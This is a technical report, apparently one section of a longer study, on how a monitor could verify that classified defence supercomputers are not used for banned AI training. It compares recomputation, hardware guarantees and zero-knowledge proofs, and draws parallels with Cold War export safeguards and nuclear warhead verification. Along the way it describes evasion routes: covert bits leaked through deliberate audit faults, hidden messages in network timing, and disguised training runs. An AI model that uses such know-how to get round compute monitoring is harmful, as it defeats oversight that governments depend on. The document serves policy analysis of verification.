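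*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output. Better prediction leaves less room to smuggle out other results. This works for a language model that outputs only a little text, but simulation checkpoints are so large that even a very small unexplained part could contain a whole AI model.

### When a check fails

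Cankaya distinguishes between kinds of failure. If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job, or the equipment may have had a fault. If the computers in the auditing room produce different results from one another, they release no answer and the parties investigate.

Even if only one honest check in a thousand failed by accident, a laboratory that faced 1,000 challenges a year would have a 63% chance of at least one failure a year. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand, learn what the usual faults look like and agree on how to investigate a failure until it is clear whether the cause was error or malice. The paper leaves the steps of that investigation to the negotiators. In a weapons hall, each further step would probably mean showing the monitor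 more of the code.

A malicious monitor could also use faults to send herself information. If her computer in the auditing room deliberately disagrees with the others, the missing answer gives her one bit, such as whether some quantity in the simulation is above a certain value. Cankaya proposes limiting the number of faults, but which checks fail also carries information. With 1,000 challenges and five permitted faults, there are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose the checks that fail, or about 43 bits. That could be enough to encode the thicknesses of four layers in a warhead to three digits each.

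The laboratory could prevent most of this by releasing only the number of failures at the end of the year. That number would convey less than three bits of information, but the monitor would have to wait up to a year to learn that something had gone wrong.

### Sites that refuse foreign equipment

A classified site may reject any device that a rival has built, however simple. A tap on an unencrypted line reads the laboratory's secrets directly, even if it sends out only hashes. The hashes could also reveal information. If the laboratory loaded a public file, the monitor might be able to identify it by hashing her own copy and finding a match.

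Encryption would help with both problems. In the design that measures unexplained output, the monitor's device records commitments to traffic that the operator has already encrypted, so her device never sees the contents and she can no longer predict the hash of a public file. She could still estimate how busy the machine was from the number of hashes. The laboratory could hide that by sending meaningless traffic to keep the rate constant, but the audit would then have to account for that traffic too.

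Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that also removes messages hidden in the timing of the traffic or in packet headers. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needs, using a "coin-flip" protocol. In the usual version, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and they combine the two, so neither can steer the result. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months with comparatively cheap parts.

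Encryption protects only the collection of records, because the computers in the auditing room still have to work on the unencrypted code. If the laboratory refuses to allow foreign computers in that room, the monitor would have to take the laboratory's word for the result or find another way to check the work.

### Other ways to check the work

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed checking AI developers' declarations by rerunning random segments of their training on trusted computers. Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share a centre for these checks. The monitor supplies, guards and runs the computers, while the operator controls the surrounding room, blocks its communications and searches people as they leave. This is simpler than using three computers that check each other. But if the centre is at a different site from the supercomputer, the weapons code has to be taken there,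 and its security then depends on the guards at that second site. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. An enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the most revealing versions, because reading the traffic between a chip and its memory would mean modifying links that carry terabytes a second and are often packaged with the chip.

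A FlexHEG would allow continuous checks at a weapons laboratory without a separate centre, but it would also place a device that both sides must trust next to every part of the secret calculation. If the device could block forbidden work, the laboratory would worry that a rival might use it to stop a warhead simulation. An enclosure that destroyed chips by mistake would also be costly in a machine with 44,544 of them.

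Some chips already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. It can sign a statement of which program it loaded, which is a form of workload attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's version on the H100 the most relevant today because the protected area is on the accelerator itself. However, it says the technology needs more research before governments could rely on it.

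Attestation would slow the laboratory's work only a little and reveal little about it, but the monitor would have to trust the chip's maker. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept an American company's signature as proof of what an American weapons laboratory was doing. The signature would also identify the program only by its hash, so someone would still have to verify that the program was a simulation.

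The security record is mixed too. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing chips could be expensive: 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation produced a certain result without revealing its secret inputs, so no foreign computer would need to be near the code. Cankaya would replace the auditing room with such proofs if they became practical. The paper cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The chip could process those tokens in about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

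This can already be useful for language models because a monitor needs to check only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs making such proofs could check a fleet of 200,000. If no proof failed in a day, the monitor could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

Physics simulations would probably be much harder to prove. zkLLM is built for language models, and a grid code has fewer of the large matrix multiplications those models use. ZKML, a more general system, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to produce a proof for a model with 189 million operations. One H100 running a simulation at a tenth of its FP64 speed performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a minute. At ZKML's rate, proving that minute of computation would take more than a century. The usual proof systems for AI also make the structure of the computation public, which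 would reveal some of a weapons code's methods. Researchers have built a version that hides the structure of image-recognition networks and reveals only their approximate size.

| Method | What both sides must trust | What could leak | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records and an auditing room | Optical parts, enclosures and guards | Activity levels and a few bits through faults, or the code if the room fails | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the hardware's price, ideally under 1% | Draft design, with some parts in development |
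| Rerunning in a shared centre | The building, its staff and the limits on its output | The code, if security fails | A small cluster and permanent guards | Not yet built when Baker and colleagues wrote |
| FlexHEG | The secure processor and its enclosure | Potentially anything on the chip, if the processor has a hidden flaw | A device for each chip or server | Scher and Thiergart estimated under two years for one version |
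| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker and its suppliers | The program's hash, or more if someone breaks the protection | Little on suitable chips, a lot if they need replacing | On sale, but not ready for a treaty |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks it | The size and often the structure of the computation | Thousands of times the original computation, or far more | Demonstrated on language models |

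### How much of it exists

The mathematical parts of recomputation are further along than the equipment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a progress report by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on network taps. Amodo finds significant progress on the algorithms, but rates the security of the recomputation servers, the installation of taps and the physical audits as not on track. Work on attacking the recomputation methods to find their weaknesses hasn't started. Lucid sells verification technology and is looking for partners for a test site, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but Cankaya's own list of gaps is similar. For example, nobody has built a fixed-circuit version of the filter for hidden messages, and the most advanced version runs on a programmable network switch.

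Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an article about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, estimates that the monitoring technology for AI data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Its writer recently recommended grants to organisations developing that technology. A weapons laboratory would also have to add hashing to its simulation codes, make their results repeatable and revalidate the codes, which could well take longer than building the taps.

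## Supercomputers exported under watch, from the 1980s

During and after the Cold War, Western governments allowed some sales of fast computers to countries they didn't trust, on condition that someone made sure the buyers didn't use them to design nuclear weapons. Monitors checked what these supercomputers were running, using much simpler methods than having rivals recompute each other's secret work in a purpose-built room, which nobody has yet built.

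In an early case, a British company wanted to sell two computers worth over £5 million to a physics institute at Serpukhov in the Soviet Union, according to Hansard (1971), the record of the British parliament. The United States objected, then gave way after talks with Britain, which promised to attach conditions to the contract. Members of parliament had asked whether President Nixon was insisting on on-site inspections, a subject that was still causing trouble in the 1980s.

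### Monsoons and missiles

India asked to buy a two-processor Cray XMP-24 supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but the US government refused to release it. In October 1987 the two governments settled on the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A written answer in Rajya Sabha (1987), the papers of India's upper house, explains that the two models used identical processors and differed only in capacity. NCMRWF, the weather centre that received the XMP-14, dedicated it in March 1989.

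American and Indian negotiators had spent a year deadlocked over safeguards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, from December 1986, says that the terms were secret but that the United States had reportedly dropped its demands that Americans operate the machine and be allowed to make surprise inspections. India had argued that both would infringe its sovereignty. The final deal seems to have kept some American presence, because Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* describes the machine as under "direct US security" until 1994.

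A second sale to India failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but India withdrew in December 1992, after Washington had argued about safeguards for two years. Stuart Auerbach reported this in a March 1993 article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small computers. The latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. The United States had no say in what the Param ran.

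China also bought American machines for its weather service. The United States approved the sale of an $8 million Cray in 1993, according to Stanford University's *Current Risks*, and IBM supplied a series of large systems to the China Meteorological Administration.

### Thirty-six conditions

The Bureau of Export Administration licensed supercomputer exports from the US. Its 1996 rule, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, lists 36 safeguards that officials could choose from. If they had imposed all 36, the buyer would have had little control over the machine.

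The buyer's own security staff guarded the building, issued passwords and read the usage logs every day. The seller's representatives guided them and had to be present at important steps, such as opening a new account. Only these representatives could see or change the operating system's source code. The seller did all the maintenance, and only its own people could reach the few spare parts kept on site. Nobody could connect the machine to an outside network without the bureau's permission.

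The rule also separated writing a program from using it. In "development mode", users could write and test programs, but the seller's representatives could limit how much of the machine they got. In "production mode", users had the whole machine but could not change anything. Before a program could run in this mode, the security staff and the seller's representatives had to certify that it fitted the approved purpose. The operating system then recorded how the program ran, so that the monitors could build a statistical profile of each job. Kimpson's detector, which learns from recordings of permitted work, uses much the same idea. Under the rule, the guards could also read any program, stop a run halfway and examine its output.

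A licence might also cap the processor time per month. That would have been useful for a weather machine, because forecasting need not take up all of the machine's time. The Christian Science Monitor says a supercomputer of this kind could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. If the centre ran only one forecast a day, the machine would have 19 hours left for other work.

Several outsiders then checked the guards. An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the buyer, audited the machine every quarter. American officials or the seller could inspect the site at short notice at least once a year and read source code, inputs and results.

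The 36 conditions were options, so they don't show how closely anyone watched a particular machine. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the agency's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out a lighter standard plan. Under it, the buyer's staff still checked users, programs and logs, and American officials could inspect, but no representative of the seller had to live at the site.

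### The supercomputer policeman

Zaphiris Christidis did this job in Beijing. IBM had sent him to China to tune weather programs, and because the export licence required an American citizen to check the logs, he became "sort of like a supercomputer policeman", as he told The Next Platform. The logs recorded details such as each program's name and running time. Every three months he sorted the jobs into groups, calculated statistics by user and application, and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. Embassy staff and Pentagon officials sometimes visited to ask for his impressions.

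He says he never saw anything remotely suspicious. He was well placed to judge, since he tuned the weather programs himself and knew how long they should take. But a name in a log is easy to change, and he joked that nobody would call a file NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe. The Next Platform adds that China was unlikely to have chosen an American machine for classified work when it had its own. His clean reports may therefore show that nobody tried to cheat on these computers, rather than that he would have caught anyone who did.

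In India, the controls on access worked at least once. Auerbach cites a 1992 Times of India report that aeronautical engineers had asked to use the weather centre's Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and were turned away. Cray's officials took this as proof that the safeguards worked. But the engineers had stated their purpose openly, and a physicist who disguised his program as a cloud model would have been harder to catch.

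The violations that became public concerned the hardware. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* describes an IBM computer in India that ran at 1.4 billion operations a second when IBM installed it under licence in 1994. IBM upgraded it twice in 1997, apparently illegally, which raised its speed to 5.8 billion. A monitor who checked only the programs it ran could have missed this fourfold increase.

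Official checks after delivery also had good reported results. *Export Controls*, a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Commerce Department had checked 104 of the 390 high-performance computers exported in fiscal year 1998 and reported favourable results for all 104. But such visits are best at confirming that a computer is still where the buyer said it would be, and provide little evidence of what it has calculated.

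### Overtaken by ordinary chips

Regulators rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The 1996 rule let American companies sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as India and China without an individual licence. Sales to military and nuclear users in those countries still required a licence above 2,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration justified the change by predicting that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available abroad within two years.

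The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO. This left the government fewer chances to impose safeguards, and exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a customer was really civilian. GAO said the study used to justify the new rule lacked evidence that such computers could no longer be controlled, and hadn't assessed what countries of concern could do with them. GAO also describes a later Energy Department study, which found that the weapons programmes of China, India and Pakistan could benefit from faster computers.

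But chips kept improving. In another review a few years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected single chips to pass 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000, the rating of a "high performance" computer in 1995. The national security agencies also told the reviewers that no definite level of computing power separated military uses from others. Buyers could also assemble powerful machines from ordinary office computers, which were too numerous for any government to guard. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

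In 2006 the government removed the separate section on high-performance computers from its export regulations but kept some of the safeguards. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a reprint of the rules in force in August 2026, still requires a signed safeguard plan for high-performance computers going to certain countries. For AI chips, it requires a purchase order and the total computing performance of the shipment.

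A fixed threshold quickly goes out of date. NCMRWF's 2001 supercomputer could do 28.8 billion operations a second, and its 2017 one could do 2.8 quadrillion, about 100,000 times as many. A single H100 is more than a thousand times as fast as the 2001 machine, even in FP64.

This would be less of a problem for an AI agreement at first, because few companies can make accelerators and nobody can replace thousands of them with a room of desktop computers. Better algorithms and low-communication training could reduce that advantage.

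### When the permitted work is the secret

The table compares the old safeguards with what a monitor would face at a defence site.

| | Exported weather computer | Defence hall under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Unclassified forecasts | Classified simulation or signal processing |
| Forbidden work | Weapons calculations of any size | Training above an agreed size |
| Who maintains the machine | The seller, from the monitor's country | The operator or its trusted suppliers |
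| What the monitor can withhold | Spare parts and future licences | Little, short of sanctions |
| Where a cheat could go instead | Any computer outside the safeguards | An undeclared hall |

Christidis knew which programs were permitted and looked for anything else. An AI monitor would know which kind of program was forbidden and would have to look for it among others that she isn't allowed to see. But she can practise on her own training runs, whereas few IBM employees can have known what a nuclear weapons code looked like in a log. She can also ignore jobs below the size threshold, which an export monitor could not safely do with small jobs.

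Still, most of the old checks would be unacceptable at a weapons laboratory. Certifying a program requires reading it, and stopping a run to inspect its output or taking a random sample of the data could expose part of a warhead's design. Even Christidis's list of programs, users and running times would reveal much of the laboratory's timetable to a foreign government. The laboratory might accept limits on outside networks, a sealed store of spare parts and an inventory of the chips. These measures control a machine's size and connections but don't show what it computes.

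The old system also relied heavily on the buyer's own security staff to read programs and logs, though the seller's people could at least watch them do it. In a defence hall, the security staff would work for the state under suspicion, and the monitor would have no way to verify what they reported.

American officials once had to judge a supercomputer sale in which the permitted use was itself secret. In October 1995, experts from five federal agencies voted against selling a Cray to Israel's defence ministry for a secret military site, because nobody could verify how it would be used there. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* says that the machine was meant for Israeli intelligence to make and break codes, and that officials feared it might be used to design nuclear weapons or long-range missiles instead. The government later approved the sale. Since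 the Pentagon provided money for the purchase, the approval probably owed more to Israel being an ally than to a new way of checking. China and the United States are not allies, so they could not settle their doubts about each other's data centres this way.

In another dispute, the two governments avoided the problem by moving the computers. Russia obtained 16 IBM supercomputers in 1996 by evading American export controls, and the machines ended up at the nuclear weapons laboratories in the closed city of Sarov. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports that, under a later agreement, they went to a civilian "open computing center". This amounts to keeping the chips out of secret sites, and it was possible because the laboratories had no right to the machines.

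### Bitcoin at Sarov

In February 2018, the main weapons institute in Sarov reported that employees had tried to use its computers for private purposes, including cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn digital coins by doing enormous numbers of simple calculations. The institute had a supercomputer capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and kept its most powerful machines on a network isolated from the internet.

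International Business Times' *Russian nuclear engineers arrested for using one of country's largest supercomputers*, relaying Russian news services, says the men tried to connect the supercomputer to the internet and the security department noticed at once. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) gives a different, later account from the court, in which Andrey Rybkin and two colleagues had been mining since May 2017 on unused work computers linked by the institute's local network. FinTech Global's *Russian nuclear scientist fined $7,000 for using a super computer* adds a defence lawyer's statement that they had written software to avoid detection. The court sentenced Rybkin to three years in a prison colony and fined another of the men, Denis Baykov, 450,000 roubles.

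Both accounts could be true if the security staff reacted quickly to an internet connection but had missed the mining itself. In that case the men went unnoticed for about nine months at one of the most closely guarded computing sites in Russia. None of these reports says that anyone discovered the mining by analysing what the computers were calculating.

At the training speed assumed by the drafters of the AI agreement, 43 H100s, about 0.2% of the imagined hall, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in nine months. A few insiders with access to idle chips could conceivably break the agreement without their government knowing. An alarm at a defence hall might therefore be caused by training that its commander doesn't know about and would honestly deny.

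The case is a poor guide to whether a monitor would catch the state itself. The miners had to hide from their employer and apparently needed an outside connection to make money. A government-ordered training run would need no internet connection, and the security department would protect it.

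## Inspecting classified warheads and tests without seeing the design

In June 2009, specialists demonstrated an instrument in Sarov, the site of a weapons institute, that measured plutonium and gave only a yes-or-no result. They had designed it for plutonium whose shape and composition were secret. Inspectors would need such instruments to verify a treaty that reduced warheads, and not only the missiles that carry them, because a state could otherwise dismantle convincing fakes and keep the real weapons.

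In warhead verification, the host owns the warhead and the inspector checks it. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), an ideal method must clear every real warhead, raise an alarm on every fake and, if the host is honest, reveal nothing except the verdict. Opening the warhead would easily meet the first two requirements, but not the third. The monitor of a defence hall has much the same problem, with simulations in place of real warheads and disguised AI training in place of fakes.

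### Measuring a few agreed properties

The plutonium in a nuclear weapon gives off gamma rays and neutrons that pass through a closed container. A full recording of this radiation could reveal secrets of the weapon's design. In the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few properties that any genuine item should have. A computer checks the recording for these properties, shows only whether each one is present, and discards all other data.

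The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists its three attributes. The item must contain plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material, and the mass must exceed an agreed threshold.

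A germanium detector measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 from the energies of their gamma rays, which differ between the two isotopes. A second instrument counts neutrons that arrive almost together. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons at once, so this count gives the mass of plutonium-240. The computer then divides that mass by the ratio to get the mass of plutonium-239. An item with 30 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06 contains 30 ÷ 0.06 = 500 grams of plutonium-239.

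Negotiators have to choose the threshold without revealing classified information. An American demonstration in 2000 set it at 500 grams because the government had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much.

A threshold that loose is easy to satisfy. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) point out in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* that weapon designs vary so much that ranges wide enough to include them all would also include other plutonium objects. A host could pass the mass test with a lump of plutonium that had never been in a warhead, though it would at least have to give up the plutonium.

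### Comparing with a trusted original

In the template method, the instrument measures a reference warhead and stores the recording. It then measures each later item of the same type and reports only whether the two recordings match. The parties don't have to agree on the measured values or even see them, so the tolerances can be tight. The recording can also include details that negotiators could not write into a treaty, such as the size and position of components inside the container. Between inspections, the parties would store the recording under a "dual key" arrangement. Engineers built one such instrument, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, in 2000 and 2001.

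A template is worthless if the reference is a fake. Kane and colleagues suggest measuring weapons at deployment sites, where a state presumably has some working ones. Alternatively, the inspector could measure many supposedly identical weapons in a depot and derive the reference from the whole set.

### A barrier that has to satisfy both sides

Both methods need an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and releases only the agreed answer. The host must be sure nothing else gets out, and the inspector must be sure the answer is true. *Measurement for Warhead Authentication* (2017) describes these requirements as ruling out two hidden functions, one that would let the host manipulate the result and one that would give the inspector access to the data. In *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, White (2012) uses "certification" for the host's examination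 of the equipment and "authentication" for the inspector's.

The Trilateral design puts the detectors and computers in shielded cabinets with one-way links to the outside. The program is stored in read-only memory, and the measurements in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. In open mode, the inspector can test the instrument on unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. In secure mode, she sees only yes or no, and a separate circuit, the security watchdog, cuts the power if anyone tries to get inside. The watchdog does not signal the mode to the measuring computers, so software rigged to give correct results only during tests would have trouble detecting one.

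American engineers showed a first version at Los Alamos in 1999, but the United States never certified it for sensitive items. In August 2000, they used an improved version to measure a real nuclear weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. It checked six attributes, including the plutonium's age and symmetry, in about an hour. Before that, the Russians had watched it measure two unclassified samples in open mode. Afterwards, they chose one of those samples to measure again in secure mode, which showed whether the two modes gave the same answers. The instrument at Sarov in 2009, a Russian-built successor to the 1999 machine, was certified for the Russian facility and had features to help an inspector authenticate it.

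The prototypes also had faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic information, and Langner and colleagues say the causes took a long time to find. They suggest showing error codes only to the host, through another one-way link. Between 2005 and 2008, an American team tried ordinary commercial parts and Windows software, reasoning that neither side was likely to have tampered with mass-produced goods. According to White, this made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

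Britain and Norway studied the procedures around such an inspection and jointly developed an information barrier. In a 2009 exercise they swapped their real roles. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and British specialists played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The exercise let them practise escorting inspectors through a sensitive site, but it couldn't test how well the arrangement protects real weapon secrets, because the mock weapon had none. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) adds that the inspectors themselves must avoid learning anything that could help spread nuclear weapons. The same would be true of an AI monitoring body with staff from countries without nuclear weapons, so a laboratory would have no right to show them its weapons code even if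 it were willing to.

### Comparing warheads without electronics

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof that uses no electronics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) explains the method and demonstrates it experimentally.

A beam of fast neutrons passes through the object and into a set of detectors, where the neutrons leave bubbles in an emulsion. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts, so the bubble counts form a picture of the inside. To hide the picture, the host secretly loads each detector with bubbles beforehand. If the reference warhead would add *T* bubbles to a detector, the host starts that detector at *N* − *T*, where *N* is the same for all detectors. A matching warhead then brings every detector to about *N*, so the inspector learns nothing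 about the design from the counts.

Suppose *N* is 1,000 and one part of the reference warhead would add 300 bubbles to a detector. The host loads that detector with 700. If a fake lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles, the total is 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000, or 32, so the excess of 100 is about three times as large and would stand out.

The host could still cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must offer several loaded sets, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the reference and which on the item. If the host has prepared one of two sets for a fake, it has a 50% chance of getting the pairing it needs, and about a 3% chance of getting it five times in a row.

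Fast-neutron measurements do not distinguish well between isotopes of the same element, so they might miss a fake warhead that contains the wrong ones. The 2017 experiment used nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which gamma rays of particular energies excite particular isotopes. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports a test with slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own set of energies. An encrypting filter is placed in the beam with the warhead, and the detector records their combined effect. The inspector can therefore compare two warheads using the same filter without getting an unobscured measurement of either.

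These methods protect the secret best when the items match. If an honest host slightly misaligned the warhead, the bubble picture would no longer be flat, and the bumps could show where some of the warhead's edges are.

### Why no treaty has used them

No arms control treaty has used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead. The big American–Russian treaties mainly limited missiles, launchers and bombers, which inspectors could count without measuring anything secret. Inspectors under the INF Treaty and New START had neutron detectors, but only for simpler jobs, such as telling two types of missile apart or confirming that an object wasn't nuclear.

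The Trilateral Initiative ended because political priorities changed in Washington and Moscow, not because the instruments had failed. But specialists still had no complex electronics that both sides could trust. There is also now no treaty under which the equipment could be used, since New START, the last one limiting American and Russian arsenals, lapsed in February 2026 (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*).

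Showing that something is not a nuclear weapon is easier. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, describes a mock inspection at a former military site in Switzerland in March 2023, in which radiation measurements confirmed that selected items were not nuclear. A monitor at a computing hall also wants to confirm an absence, that of a large training run. But plutonium emits neutrons that its owner can't stop and can hide only with heavy shielding. Training has no known emission that the programmer can't alter and that simulations never produce.

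### Permitted and forbidden nuclear experiments

The closest nuclear parallel to a compute threshold comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids any nuclear explosion. The United States interprets this as a ban on self-sustaining chain reactions, however small. Laboratories may still compress plutonium with ordinary explosives inside an underground steel vessel and start a chain reaction, as long as it dies out. If *N* is the number of neutrons, it changes at the rate

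d*N*/d*t* = α*N*.

The experiment is permitted if it is subcritical, meaning α stays negative, and forbidden if it is supercritical, meaning α becomes positive even briefly. No one can detect the difference from off site.

The table gives the energy released at different levels, as the equivalent weight of TNT. The figures come from *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2023), a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, and the head of the test-ban organisation.

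| TNT equivalent | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 0.1 milligrams | A planned American subcritical experiment |
| A few tens of grams | The level above which the reaction must have been supercritical |
| Up to 500 grams | American supercritical tests of 1958–61 |
| About 500 tonnes | The smallest explosion the worldwide monitoring system can reliably detect |

An inspector could settle many cases afterwards, because the split atoms leave radioactive products in the vessel. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulation. The method uses a detector outside the vessel to compare gamma rays from these products with those from the remaining plutonium. This comparison alone can't determine the energy released, because twice the energy from twice the plutonium would leave the same proportion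 of products. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on 66 million simulated recordings with different amounts of plutonium, wall thicknesses and delays.

With a limit of 10 kilograms of TNT, the classifier missed 2% of tests at 13 kilograms and wrongly flagged 13% of tests at 9 kilograms. It made almost no mistakes further from the limit. These results are for simulated vessels, and real debris might be messier. The American interpretation also depends on the sign of α, but the method measures the energy released instead. Below a few tens of grams, a forbidden test can look like a permitted one. The researchers suggest that a limit on energy might be easier to verify, and AI negotiators could similarly find it easier to limit total operations than to define training.

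A nuclear inspector has two advantages over someone monitoring a defence computing hall. First, a permitted nuclear experiment releases less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy of a clearly forbidden one, whereas a permitted simulation can use as many operations as a forbidden training run. Second, debris from the experiment is still measurable a year later, whereas a chip keeps no trace of last month's calculations. Sealed records are meant to provide such a trace. The nuclear method still depends on the host's cooperation, because states currently bury the vessels after use and would have to keep them for inspection.

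### The offer to watch each other's experiments

Jones and von Hippel called for openness about subcritical experiments in the 1990s, when the US Department of Energy hadn't agreed to release any physical data showing that the experiments were subcritical. The department's position had softened by June 2023. In *Remarks by NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at the CTBT*, Hruby (2023), then head of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, offered to host international observers for research on monitoring. She was also open to countries bringing radiation detectors to each other's experiments. The United States had carried out 33 subcritical experiments by then and planned about three a year by the end of the decade.

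By mid-October 2023, the United States had apparently not put the idea in writing, and neither Russia nor China had accepted or rejected it. Relations have since got worse. In October 2025, President Trump ordered the resumption of nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China said it was keeping to its moratorium, and the test-ban organisation said its sensors had detected nothing like a nuclear test that day. But the United States accused China of muffling its tests, and the sensors would have missed a small enough explosion even without muffling. Russia says it will test only if the United States does so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

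The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia. In TASS's *US must build trust with Russia, China* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association was still urging the United States to hold technical talks on the measures it had suggested in 2023. The delay matters for an AI agreement because the same three governments would have to agree to let each other's instruments into similar places.

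### From warheads to programs

An attribute for a computing hall might be that its network carries no sustained training-like traffic. An information barrier could take detailed readings at the switches and report only whether the hall has this attribute, so the monitor would never see the message sizes that reveal a simulation's resolution. But the negotiators would have to define "training-like" without knowing the classified simulation software. A strict limit on traffic volume would flag legitimate programs that use Fourier transforms, while a loose one would miss training that needs little communication. The laboratory could declassify an upper limit on its traffic, as the United States declassified its 500-gram figure, if it was sure that the number revealed nothing important.

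A template would be a recorded signature of an approved program, perhaps its power use and traffic together. It would resemble the baselines Kimpson recorded from chips, but the recording would stay behind the barrier, so the laboratory could allow much more detailed measurements. Warheads of one type should be nearly identical, but a laboratory has little reason to run exactly the same simulation twice. The template's tolerance would therefore have to cover every permitted input, and it might then be so wide that training would also match.

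A trustworthy reference is also harder to find for computing jobs than for warheads. A warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile is probably real, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. Inspectors can't assume the same about a job picked at random from a supercomputer, since the operator would lose only a few hours of computing by running disguised training that day.

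Glaser, Barak and Goldston's method has a similar difficulty. The laboratory could in principle load an instrument with the complement of a program's power trace, so that an exact repeat produced a flat line. But unlike a warhead, which stays still during the measurement, a program on thousands of chips never repeats its timing exactly. Small delays would leave spikes wherever the program changed phase, and those spikes would reveal the timing of its phases.

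The biggest difference between checking warheads and checking computers is how long a result stays valid. Once an inspector has confirmed a warhead, she can seal the container, and the result holds as long as the seal does. A computer can switch programs in seconds, so the barrier would have to run continuously, and any gap would count as unexplained computing.

Gaps would be common. The team that built the instrument from commercial parts estimated an 82.5% chance that it would run for ten years without needing a replacement part. That is good for one instrument, but the hall would need 2,500 to have one for each eight-chip server, and about 48 would fail every year at the same rate. If each repair took a week, the failures would use up nearly a quarter of the computing that a monitor may leave unexplained under the draft agreement's ban. Some failures might also appear only in secure mode,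 where neither side could easily tell a broken part from sabotage.

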